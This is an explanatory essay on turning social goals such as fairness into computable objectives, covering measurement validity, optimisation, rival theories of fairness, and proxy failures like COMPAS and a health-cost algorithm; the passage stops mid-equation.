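# Turning Fairness, Cooperation and Risk Reduction into Computable Objectives

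## Social goals and computable objectives: the terms and the steps

Turning a social goal into a computable objective means restating an aim such as fairness, cooperation or lower risk in a form that a computer can work with. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and it needs a number to maximise or minimise, or a condition to check. "Treat applicants fairly" is neither, so somebody has to supply one. The people who do this draw on two older bodies of work: the measurement methods that social scientists developed to study things like intelligence and democracy, and optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best of many possible choices.

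Hiring shows why it is hard to restate a social goal as a computable objective. An employer may want personable salespeople but have records of past employees' sales, not of how personable they were. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how such an employer may come to define a "good" employee as the one with the highest predicted sales, which turns hiring into a sales-forecasting problem. Passi and Barocas also spent six months observing a corporate data science team, whose members negotiated the definition of the problem as they worked and rarely raised moral considerations explicitly. This was one team in one company, but its situation does not seem unusual.

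### What people can observe and what they must infer

Social scientists use the term "construct" for an abstract property that nobody can observe directly, such as fairness, trust or need. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) explains the idea by comparing a person's height with their socioeconomic status.

Height is observable. Each ruler reading equals the true height plus some error, ĥ = h + ε, and if the errors average to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. The person measuring must first decide, for example, whether shoes count, or whether standing height is the right quantity for someone who uses a wheelchair. Errors also do not always average to zero. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so the mean of many self-reports would still be too high, especially for men.

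Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position in relation to others, cannot be measured directly. Researchers have to infer it from observable things such as income, wealth, education and occupation, using a theory of how these relate to status. The simplest method is to use income as a proxy, an observable quantity that takes the place of the construct. This assumes that status equals income and that recorded income equals true income.

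Either assumption can fail. The first fails for an artist with a fortune and a small income, whose status is higher than the income suggests. The second failed in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, which added up a claimant's wages over a one-month window starting when the person applied. As Jacobs and Wallach recount from a Human Rights Watch report, two monthly salary payments of £1,000 each, made on 30 March and 29 April, could fall in the same window. The system then calculated the claimant's monthly earnings as £2,000 and reduced the benefit.

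An operationalisation is a procedure or formula that turns a stated meaning into something computable. For example, "status equals income" is a crude operationalisation of socioeconomic status.

### Four levels between an idea and a number

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, adapts a scheme from political science that separates four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is the one explicit definition a particular project adopts. Measurement instruments are the tools and rules for obtaining numbers, such as a questionnaire or instructions for people who label text. The measurements are the numbers themselves. The paper's running example is the amount of text demeaning to social groups that an AI system produces.

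| Passage between levels | What people decide | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept to systematised concept (systematisation) | Which meaning they intend, and which observable things indicate it | Consider women, people over 40 and people with disabilities; count phrases that liken a group to animals, objects or a disease |
| Systematised concept to measurement instruments (operationalisation) | How to obtain the numbers | Who labels the text (linguists, members of the groups, paid online workers), under what instructions, and how to add up the labels |
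| Measurement instruments to measurements (application) | What to apply the instruments to | Which of the system's outputs to sample, and from what uses |

A project may also have to return to an earlier step. For example, a member of one of the groups might point out that the definition leaves out slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". The project then has to revise the definition and everything that depends on it. These checks concern construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the intended construct.

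Keeping the definition separate from the instruments allows people who could never inspect software to read the definition and object to it. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) goes further and involves members of the affected communities in writing the definition.

Many AI research projects go straight from naming a concept to measuring it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so roughly two papers in five had a definition that most specialists would accept. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately well,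 but an error of several points would not change the overall finding. AI may increase the temptation to skip the steps between naming and measuring, because it can now draft scoring rules with very little effort. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026), which deals with economics research, leaves the choice among such rules to theory and knowledge of the setting.

### Optimisation, with five inspectors and ten restaurants

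Once a goal has a measurable form, a computer can search for the best way to pursue it. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe describe a division of labour in which the user states what a good answer is and an algorithm finds one.

Suppose a city has five inspectors, who can each visit one restaurant today. Ten restaurants are due for a visit, five on each side of a river. For each restaurant, someone has estimated the chance that an inspector would find a serious hygiene violation.

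| Side of the river | Estimated chance of a violation at each restaurant |
|---|---|
| North | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 |
| South | 0.22, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 |

A possible solution is any choice of five restaurants, and there are 252 of them. The objective function gives every solution a number, which the algorithm tries to make as large or as small as possible. Here it is the expected number of violations found, which is the sum of the five chances. In symbols, let x be 1 for a restaurant that gets a visit and 0 for one that does not:

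maximise p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₁₀x₁₀, subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ = 5,

where each p is the estimated chance from the table. The best choice takes the top four restaurants in the north and the top one in the south, for a total of 1.52.

Suppose the city council finds a four-to-one split of visits unacceptable and requires at least two on each side. This is a constraint, a condition that every acceptable solution must meet, regardless of its effect on the objective. It rules out 52 of the 252 choices, including the best one. The best remaining choice replaces the northern restaurant at 0.25 with the southern one at 0.15, and the total falls from 1.52 to 1.42. The higher figure is the unconstrained optimum, the best value of the objective without the social requirement. (The limit of five visits still applies. Without it, the answer would be to visit all ten.) The council's rule therefore reduces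 the expected number of violations found by 0.10 a day, or one violation in every ten such days. The council could instead have built its concern into the objective, the other route that Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) mention in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*.

"Best" here means best by the chosen objective. Passi and Barocas quote an example from American college admissions. A college can spend a $20,000 scholarship on one poor student's full tuition, or split it into four $5,000 discounts for wealthier applicants who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of the four then pays the remaining $15,000 a year, which brings in $240,000 over four years. If the objective is revenue, the split is the correct answer, and improving the algorithm will not change that. A college that sought the most diverse class with a given graduation rate would be solving a different problem.

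### The people around the program

The program's solution is only a plan, which inspectors have to carry out and their managers may alter. The outcome therefore depends on the people and institutions around the program as well as on the program. Scholars of science and technology call such a combination of technical and social parts a sociotechnical system.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, give the example of a risk score that an American judge sees before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the tool guarantees equal treatment by recommending release for 80 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If the judge overrides ten of these recommendations in one group and none in the other, 70 people are released from one group and 80 from the other, so the guarantee fails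 even though the program worked perfectly. Having an employee approve the output is a common remedy, but Dolata and colleagues doubt that it is enough, because employees often rationalise what an algorithm produces instead of checking it.

Chicago faced a real version of the inspectors problem. The city's health department inspects more than 16,000 food establishments, and in 2015 data scientists built a model that estimates the chance of a "critical" violation, the kind most likely to make people ill. In a simulation, they reordered two months of past inspections to put the riskiest establishments first. Inspectors following that order would have found critical violations seven days earlier on average.

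In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021) examined who benefited from the seven-day gain. The model's inputs included which of six groups the inspector belonged to. One group reported critical violations in 41% of its inspections and another in 2.5%. The gap was much the same among restaurants that more than one group had visited, so it came mainly from the inspectors. The model's published coefficients imply that sending the strictest group instead of the most lenient one to the same restaurant multiplied the estimated odds of a violation by about 17, while a critical violation at the previous visit multiplied them by only about 1.35. The model was therefore largely ranking inspectors, and because inspectors work in particular areas, violations in two of the city's nine regions would have taken at least ten days longer than average to find.

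Singh and colleagues first tried to repair this by retraining the model. Four different versions reduced the disparity but didn't remove it. Changing how the department used the original model worked better. When they sorted each inspector group's list by risk separately, instead of sorting the whole city's inspections together, the differences between the strictest and most lenient groups became negligible. This was also a simulation, and it ignored travel time, but it accounted for how many inspections each group can do in a day. The original reordering did not. It would have had the strictest inspectors working first while the others waited, so some of the seven-day gain may have been an artifact of the simulation.

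### The six steps

Getting from a social goal to a program in use takes six steps, and each can go wrong in its own way.

1. Meaning: say which sense of the word the program is to serve. If nobody does, the sense gets fixed by accident, usually by whatever data are at hand.
2. Proxy: choose something observable to stand for the goal. The proxy may follow something else, as Chicago's critical violations followed the strictness of inspectors.
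3. Criterion: choose the formal test that a good result must pass, for example equal average waiting times in all regions. Two reasonable criteria can conflict, so that passing one means failing the other.
4. Encoding: write the criterion into the optimisation problem. A requirement can be so strict that little of the original benefit survives, or so loose that it changes nothing.
5. Solving: find the best solution, or a good one. Outside certain well-behaved classes of problem an exact answer is often out of reach, and Boyd and Vandenberghe warn that common shortcuts give no sign of how far from the best their answer lies.
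6. Checking: compare what happens in use with the original goal. A check that relies on the same faulty proxy will miss the fault, because the program and the test share it.

In practice, people go back and forth between the steps. A team that finds its definition too expensive to measure will change the definition, which is sensible as long as someone recognizes that the goal has changed too.

### Two kinds of disagreement

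People may disagree about what such a program's goal means or, if they agree on that, about how well a formula captures it. Both disagreements arose over Chicago's model. In an earlier analysis, Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic objected that the model was unfair to restaurants because a restaurant's risk score depended on which inspector was coming. Singh and colleagues shared this concern but were mainly concerned with fairness to nearby residents. Inspection records cannot be used to decide whether fairness to restaurants or to residents should come first.

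Even if everyone accepts the residents' claim and takes it to mean that violations should come to light equally soon in every region, the average delay at restaurants in a region may not be a good formula for that. People eat outside their own neighbourhood, and Singh and colleagues concede that matching restaurants to nearby residents is a rough approximation. Better data would help here, such as a survey of where people eat.

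Jacobs and Wallach argue that the best-known disputes over fairness formulas are about what fairness means. Their main case is COMPAS, a score used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. The two sides' formulas expressed different ideas of what fairness requires. Selbst and colleagues add that people cannot choose between conflicting definitions by mathematics alone. If the parties argue in formulas anyway, the defendants, who have the most at stake, can hardly take part. Values also enter through the proxy used to measure reoffending. COMPAS counts a new arrest as a new offence, so police decisions about whom to arrest affect the score.

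## Deciding which meaning of fairness is intended

People can use mathematics to work out what follows from a definition of fairness, but they have to choose the definition themselves, because every proof has to start from one. They seldom agree on which definition to choose.

### Disputes that do not end

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, described a class of concepts that people go on disputing for good reasons. Gallie illustrates this with an invented sport, something like skittles. It has no points, referees or seasons, and the champions are the team that plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction. Every team has modelled its play on the same early team, but each admired something different in it, so each team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs are the true champions.

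An essentially contested concept, on this account, meets seven conditions. People use it to express approval of an achievement that has several parts, which they can rank differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it. Each party knows that others dispute its use of the word and has some grasp of their reasons. All the rival uses derive from an example whose authority everyone accepts, and competition between them plausibly helps to develop what was good in that example. Without a shared example or useful competition, the parties may just be confused and using one word for two different things.

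Gallie's examples include democracy and social justice. Some people take social justice to mean that individuals get what they merit, and others that everyone who cooperates is assured of a decent life. Jacobs and Wallach extend the idea to fairness and find the same kind of dispute well beyond the COMPAS case. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether an algorithm should treat similar individuals similarly or treat groups similarly. A lender can approve equal shares of men and women yet reject a well-qualified woman and accept a less qualified one. How much that matters depends on how much weight individual experience should have, which is a question about values. Even people who favor treating similar individuals similarly disagree about what makes two people similar.

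It is less clear that fairness meets all of Gallie's conditions, since it is hard to name one original example from which every use of the word descends. Some disputes about fairness are probably just confusion over what the word means. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, blame part of the bitterness over COMPAS on a lack of clarity about how each side was assessing fairness. Disciplines also use the word differently. In machine learning it usually means that predictions are statistically independent of attributes such as gender, as Endriss (2024) points out in *Fairness*, a lecture for AI students, while in philosophy and economics it means that decisions adequately balance the interests of everyone they affect. Lawyers often care most about how someone reached a decision.

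One way to tell a real dispute from a confusion is to have each side state its meaning without using the word "fair". If they then stop disagreeing, the dispute was about vocabulary. The COMPAS dispute was real by this test, because people who understood both formulas still disagreed about which one a court should satisfy.

### One bed and three patients

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and three patients who need it. Anna is otherwise healthy, Boris has terminal cancer, and Clara is a nurse who caught an infection from a patient. The figures below are invented averages that account for the chance of dying this week.

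| Patient | Years of life without the bed | Years with the bed | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Boris | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Clara | 2 | 20 | 18 |

A hospital whose only aim was to save as many years of life as possible would give the bed to Anna, but few of the main accounts of fairness support that choice as directly.

**Priority to the worst off.** The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. His answer included the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. As a formula, this becomes maximin, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Maximin gives the bed to Boris, who would be worst off without it, with one year to live. The worst-off patient is then Clara, with two years, and no other choice gives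 a higher minimum.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, used nearly the same case against Rawls. Two patients have pneumonia, one of them also has terminal cancer, and there is only one dose of an antibiotic. Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought it plainly wrong to give the dose to the dying patient. He objected that maximin gives absolute priority to the worst off, so that a tiny gain for them outweighs any loss to others. Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", unsuited to a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that a whole country faces the same choice when it divides medical resources between the patients who would benefit most and the most hopelessly ill, and asked at what number of people moral principles are supposed to change.

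Harsanyi's answer is strong against anyone who would use maximin to run a national health budget. It is weaker against Rawls, whose principles, as Gibson (2021) explains, apply to a society's basic institutions. Gibson argues that a Rawlsian approach to health care would start with whether the procedures for allocating it are fair. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also separates maximin as a standard for distribution from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Harsanyi's other examples, about people too cautious ever to board a plane, therefore do not count directly against the standard for distribution.

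Even the wording of the difference principle affects which distributions it allows. Suppose two people have 5 and 8 units of some good, and a change would give them 5 and 10. Gibson discusses the philosopher Cohen's observation that one version of the principle forbids inequalities unless they make the worst off better off, which rules out the change. Another version requires only that the worst off do as well as they can, which allows it. A programmer would have to pick one version, although Gibson thinks Rawls never meant the principle to settle every such case.

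The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness is about satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A bed can't be divided in proportion, so Broome's substitute is a weighted lottery, as Sharadin (2016) explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*. A programmer could implement this lottery perfectly and somebody would still have to decide what makes a claim strong. If strength is the number of years gained, the chances are 60% for Anna, 4% for Boris and 36% for Clara. If strength is urgency, so that a patient with half as much time left without the bed has twice the claim, the chances are about 6%, 63% and 31%.

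**Equal treatment.** If all three claims are equally strong, each patient gets a one-in-three chance. But leaving the bed empty would also treat them equally. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as accepting that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if it is nothing. An algorithm with equality as its only objective could therefore leave the bed empty, which would help no one.

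Broome does not think fairness is all that matters. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that one should save the five without tossing it because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. A hospital therefore has to say whether calling an allocation "fair" refers to one consideration among several or is its final verdict on what to do.

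**Desert.** Some people would say that Clara has earned the bed because she fell ill while looking after others. But the hospital would then have to judge how its patients have lived, and the same reasoning might send a heavy smoker to the back of the queue.

**Fair procedure.** Suppose the hospital's published rule is order of arrival. If Clara came first, she gets the bed fairly. If she came last and a doctor moved her up the list because they work together, the decision is unfair, even though she gets the bed in both cases and the table of years is the same.

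### Four obstacles to an exact definition

Four separate obstacles make fairness hard to define, and they call for different remedies.

People disagree about what fairness means. Anna's, Boris's and Clara's supporters can accept every figure in the table and still want different things. Someone with the authority to choose a meaning has to do so and take responsibility for the choice.

One person can also hold conflicting demands of fairness. A doctor may want every patient to have an equal chance and also want the sickest to go first. Something similar holds for COMPAS, where a theorem shows that both sides' fairness formulas can't be satisfied together as long as the two groups reoffend at different rates. Resolving such a conflict means deciding which demand to relax and by how much.

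What counts as fair depends on the context, so a definition that suits one setting needs to be re-examined before it is used in another. Selbst and colleagues compare a program that screens job applications with one that scores defendants. In hiring, a wrongly rejected applicant loses the chance at the job, while a wrongly accepted one gives the employer a little extra work at the interview stage. In a criminal court, the errors that keep people locked up may matter most.

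Finally, part of fairness lies in how people make decisions and whether others can challenge them. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to see this the "formalism trap". Under a guideline in American employment law, a hiring process is suspect if one group's hiring rate is below 80% of another's. An employer who hires 30 of every 100 male applicants and 20 of every 100 female applicants falls below that threshold, at 67%. Computer scientists have turned this guideline into a measure of bias, but in law it is only the first step in a case, and two employers with the same hiring rates can receive opposite verdicts. The employer may show that its hiring test was related to the job and a business necessity, and the applicant may then show that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

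A formula can include some of this, since an auditor could count how many patients received reasons or how many appeals were answered within a week. But the right to contest a decision includes the right to contest the formula behind it, and the formula cannot include that right as a term. Exercising it requires an appeals body with the power to change the formula.

Formalism is one of five "abstraction traps" that Selbst and colleagues describe, all of which come from leaving out the society around a program. The hospital could fall into any of them.

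| Trap | What designers overlook | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The people who act on the output | Doctors override the ranking more often for some patients than for others |
| Portability | Differences between settings | A children's hospital adopts the ranking unchanged |
| Formalism | Procedure, context and the right to contest | The ranking passes its fairness test, and patients cannot appeal |
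| Ripple effect | How a tool changes the behaviour and values around it | Staff start to think mainly about years gained, because the screen displays them |
| Solutionism | The possibility that technology is not the best answer | A second bed would help more than a better ranking |

Solutionism is the easiest of these for a technical team to miss, because people hired to build a ranking have little reason to suggest adding beds instead.

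### Whether there is a right answer

None of this proves that fairness has no correct definition. People disagreed for centuries about whether the Earth moves, and one side was right. Gallie argues that scientists have accepted methods for deciding between rival hypotheses, while people disputing a contested concept have no such general method. That makes agreement unlikely, but some answers can still be better than others. In Gallie's example, a wavering supporter of one team may see a rival team play and recognise more fully something they already valued in the game. Gallie holds that this gives the supporter a good reason to change sides, and that even opponents who don't switch can recognise the strength of that reason.

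Mathematics can also help people choose between contested meanings of fairness. Endriss describes the axiomatic method, in which people first agree on properties that any acceptable rule must have (the axioms) and then check which rules have them. Three common rules compare outcomes by the sum of everyone's benefits, the smallest benefit, or the product of the benefits. One possible axiom, scale independence, requires that the comparison not change when one person measures their own benefit in different units.

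The hospital table can illustrate the axiom if its figures are treated as the patients' own ratings of each outcome. If Boris switches from rating out of 5 to rating out of 100, his ratings of 1 and 3 become 20 and 60.

| Bed goes to | Sum | Smallest | Product | Sum after the switch | Smallest after the switch | Product after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 43 | 1 | 80 | 62 | 2 | 1,600 |
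| Boris | 15 | 2 | 60 | 72 | 2 | 1,200 |
| Clara | 31 | 1 | 200 | 50 | 10 | 4,000 |

Before the switch, the three rules favour three different patients. After it, the sum favours Boris instead of Anna, and the smallest value favours Clara instead of Boris, although nothing about the patients has changed. Only the product gives the same answer both times. Anyone who accepts scale independence and has only these three rules to choose from must therefore choose the product.

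But they don't have to accept it. Years of life are measured in the same unit for everyone, so multiplying only Boris's figures by 20 would count each of his years as 20 of Anna's. Harsanyi's argument about the antibiotic assumes that we can compare how much different people benefit, and anyone who agrees with that has no reason to want a rule that ignores such comparisons. The disagreement is now about the axiom instead of the rule, which is still progress because people who can't judge a formula can often judge whether a change of units should matter.

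Moral realists and anti-realists disagree about what a hospital is doing when it picks a definition of fairness. Realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so they see the definition as an attempt to get something right, and it could be wrong even if everybody agreed to it. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths, so they see the definition as a choice. They can still criticise the choice if it contradicts itself, rests on false beliefs about the patients, or clashes with what its supporters say about other cases. Gallie's position is somewhere between the two. He rejects the view that moral disputes have no real content beyond the empirical facts, but grants that differences of attitude which no logic can justify underlie such disputes.

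Impartiality has not reliably produced agreement, though some philosophers have hoped it would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, David Hume thought that people's moral judgements agree because people can imagine an impartial point of view. Rawls and Harsanyi both imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society, but Rawls arrived at priority for the worst off and Harsanyi at utilitarianism. Impartiality rules out giving the bed to a doctor's friend, but it does not decide between Anna and Boris.

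Realists and anti-realists can both recommend that the hospital write down its definition of fairness, give reasons for it and stay open to objections. But a realist can treat a unanimous vote of patients as evidence that the definition is right, while many anti-realists think a definition can have little more authority than such agreement gives it.

### Who to ask, what to write down and how to review it

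The hospital should ask the people its rule will affect as well as those who will run it. Amsterdam, for example, consulted a council of welfare recipients about its system for screening benefit applications. Selbst and colleagues warn that researchers can give undue influence to some groups merely because they already know them. A hospital planning to rank patients by years of life gained would need to hear from disabled people, some of whom have shorter life expectancies and would rank lower for that reason. *Fairness versus doing the most good* (Broome, 1994) discusses a related conflict over how Oregon's plan for rationing medical care treated disabilities.

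Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, offer a useful form for the written definition. Although they designed it for AI systems that generate text and images, it suits the hospital too. The writer has to name three things: the benefit or harm at stake, the factors that may justify unequal treatment (morally decisive), and the factors that may not (morally arbitrary). The hospital might name years of life as the benefit, urgency and years gained as decisive, and wealth and ethnicity as arbitrary. Fairness then requires

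F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d),

where F is the distribution of the benefit b, d stands for the decisive factors, and s and s′ are any two sets of arbitrary ones. In words, rich and poor patients with the same urgency and the same expected gain must have the same prospects.

The form makes it easy to see what people disagree about. Clara's supporters want to count her service as decisive, and others will call her service arbitrary. But the equation compares only patients who are alike in the decisive factors, so a hospital could satisfy it while always giving the bed to whoever would gain least. The document also has to specify how to rank patients by the decisive factors. It should record which meanings the hospital rejected and why, who made the decision, which uses the definition covers, and how a patient can appeal.

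In *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, Fish and Stark (2021) suggest two criteria for the review. The model must be reasonably related to the value it represents, and people must use it for a purpose that supports that value. A ranking could meet the first criterion but fail the second, for instance if managers used it to justify closing beds. Fish and Stark want modellers to make the value clear enough for others to understand and contest. They draw on earlier design research that treats a value as a hypothesis to try out in a particular situation.

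Before anyone programs the definition, reviewers who did not write it can each apply it to the same twenty patients. If they reach different answers, the wording is unclear. If they all reach an answer that seems wrong, they have to judge how serious the fault is. Rawls cautioned that a counterexample may only confirm that a theory is wrong somewhere, as all theories presumably are. Harsanyi replied that a counterexample to a theory's basic principle is much more serious than a counterexample to a detail. If the definition only lacks an exception, the hospital can amend it, but if the bad result follows from the central idea, the hospital has to reconsider which meaning of fairness it intends.

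### Using AI to draft a definition

This work is slow, which is one reason people skip it. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could produce a usable first draft. They chose hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy (roughly, how empathetic an AI system seems to its users) because earlier papers had already defined both. They did not test fairness.

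Each draft consisted of sentence patterns with slots, such as "text that references [target group] and conveys [hate expression] toward that group", plus definitions of everything that could fill a slot. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to produce drafts in two ways. The direct method used a single request. The multi-agent method had one AI agent review the literature, others play a panel of experts with different viewpoints, and a final pair take turns writing and criticising the draft. For comparison, the researchers put the definitions from the earlier papers into the same format by hand.

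Two experts, one for each concept, each spent about 15 hours scoring the results from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. The direct method left no record of its reasoning, so the last three scores do not apply to it.

| | Hate: multi-agent | Hate: direct | Hate: earlier paper | Empathy: multi-agent | Empathy: direct | Empathy: earlier paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
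| Ease of turning into a measurement | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Fineness of distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Traceable decisions and real sources | 3 | – | 4 | 2 | – | 5 |
| Confidence in coverage | 4 | – | 4 | 4 | – | 4 |
| Relevance to those concerned | 4 | – | 2 | 4 | – | 4 |

The AI drafts did as well as or better than the earlier papers on most of the first three rows, but the papers were not written for this format, so they were easy to match. The multi-agent method did not produce better definitions than a single request. Its advantage was that it left a record, though it still scored below the papers for traceability. The most common fault was inconsistency. One draft defined race and ethnicity as "references to groups by race and ethnicity". Another reduced emotional support to a search for phrases like "here for you". The o3 model dates from 2025, and newer models may well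 avoid such mistakes.

The same model can also draft quite different definitions of the same concept, and a better model would not necessarily fix this. Agarwal and colleagues labelled the same texts using different drafts and calculated how much knowing one draft's labels reduced the uncertainty about another's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For the two AI drafts, the figures were 0.39 and 0.51 for hate-based rhetoric, depending on the direction of prediction, and only 0.28 and 0.32 for digital empathy. A team that accepts the first draft has therefore chosen one meaning without seeing the others, which writing a definition was supposed to prevent.

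The study is small, and both experts were co-authors who could often recognise which method had produced a draft. Nobody tested whether the drafts lead to better measurements or save practitioners time. Agarwal and colleagues present the drafts as starting points for people to revise, and accept that a simulated panel cannot replace real experts or affected communities. An AI agent playing a disabled patient might well raise the right objection to ranking by years gained, but it has no standing to accept the rule on anyone's behalf.

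## Choosing something measurable to stand for the goal

When a hospital has agreed to help the patients with the greatest need, it still has to decide how to measure need. Its records contain bills, diagnoses and blood tests but no direct measure of need, so somebody has to choose which of these to use instead.

American health systems make this choice when they select patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They want to enrol the patients who would benefit most, but benefit is hard to estimate because it is the difference between how a patient fares in the program and how the same patient would have fared outside it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) explains that health systems therefore assume the patients with the greatest needs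 will benefit most. Many prediction tools are built on the further assumption that these patients will also have the highest medical costs. With these two substitutions, the task becomes forecasting spending, for which insurers have plenty of data.

Costs stop reflecting need when people with the same illness get different amounts of care. Suppose spending equals need multiplied by access, where need is the cost of all the care a patient ought to get and access is the share they get. In an invented example, two patients each need $10,000 of care, but one gets 90% of it and the other gets 70%. They cost $9,000 and $7,000, so even a perfect forecast of spending ranks the first patient higher. The second patient would have to need about $12,900 of care to get the same score. More data would not help, because the error always lowers the scores of people with poor access and so doesn't average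 out.

### Eight questions about a proxy

Jacobs and Wallach bring together one test of reliability (does the measure give consistent results?) and seven of validity (does it measure the right thing?) from psychology, education and political science. The table states each test as a question and applies it to the earlier example of income as a measure of socioeconomic status.

| Test | What the designer asks | Income as a measure of status |
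|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | If the thing itself has not changed, do we get the same result at another time? | Under Universal Credit, a claimant's monthly earnings depended on the day the counting window opened |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A chief executive comes out above a barista |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything in the meaning we chose, and nothing else, and combine the parts correctly? | It leaves out wealth, education and occupation |
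| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing that have already passed such tests? | It agrees only partly with a fuller measure, and the differences point to what is missing |
| Discriminant validity | Does it follow some other thing more or less closely than it should? | Status is related to both gender and race, so a perfect match with gender, or no link with race, would be a warning |
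| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that we did not use to build it? | It should help to predict what people buy |
| Hypothesis validity | Do well-supported findings reappear when we use it? | People with lower incomes mostly have worse health, but wealthy students have low incomes and good health |
| Consequential validity | What happens to people when we act on it, and can we accept that? | Claimants with two paydays in one window lose benefits |

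Validity is a matter of degree, so a designer has to weigh the answers together. Face validity is weak evidence by itself, and predictive and hypothesis validity are hard enough to separate that some researchers merge them. Predictive validity is easy to confuse with a routine engineering check, in which engineers hold back some of their data and test how well the program predicts the same quantity there. A program could forecast next year's income very accurately even if income were a poor measure of status.

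### Teacher scores and arrests

Many American school districts rate teachers with "value-added" models, which use changes in pupils' test scores as a proxy for how effective a teacher is. In one widely used version, a pupil's score is the sum of the district average, the effects of the pupil's current and earlier teachers (each weighted by their share of the teaching time), and random error. The formula has no term for the pupil's home or health.

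Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 on such a model one year and 96 the next. Jacobs and Wallach, who take the case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, think it extremely unlikely that the quality of Clifford's teaching changed that much.

Chance alone can make such scores unstable. Suppose teachers' true effects have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3 points, while influences unrelated to the teacher have a standard deviation of 15 points across individual pupils' results. In a class of 25, the average of those other influences has a standard deviation of 15/√25 = 3 points. Teachers then account for 3²/(3² + 3²), or half, of the variance in scores, and luck accounts for the other half. Averaging over three years' classes would raise the teachers' share to 75%.

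Averaging does not remove errors that recur every year. One widely used model consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more non-white pupils, poorer pupils, pupils in special education and pupils learning English. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that these scores reflect social inequalities than that better teachers happen to avoid those schools. If so, the model lacks discriminant validity. Convergent validity is doubtful too, since another teacher, Sarah Wysocki, got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. Districts have dismissed teachers because of low scores, and schools have responded by teaching to the test.

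Arrests raise a different problem, because the usual checks can make them look like a good proxy. Counting any new arrest within two years as reoffending, as COMPAS does, leaves out offences that never lead to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. Suppose 40 of every 100 released defendants reoffend in each of two districts, but police arrest 30 of them in one district and 15 in the other. A program that forecasts arrests perfectly will put the risks at 30% and 15%. It will pass any test against arrest records and agree with rival scores that use arrests, so a test of convergent validity would wrongly suggest that it measures reoffending. Exposing the fault requires a measure that doesn't come from the police, such as a confidential survey, although people may lie in those. And if the police patrol the first district more heavily because of its scores, they will make more arrests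 there, which will appear to confirm the forecast.

### Spending as a measure of health need

Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the inputs, predictions and objective function of a widely used commercial algorithm, which outside researchers rarely get. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. This one used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically put forward for care management, and doctors were asked to consider others who scored above the 55th percentile.

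The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured, from 2013 to 2015. The researchers checked whether a given score meant the same thing in both groups. In symbols, the condition is

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

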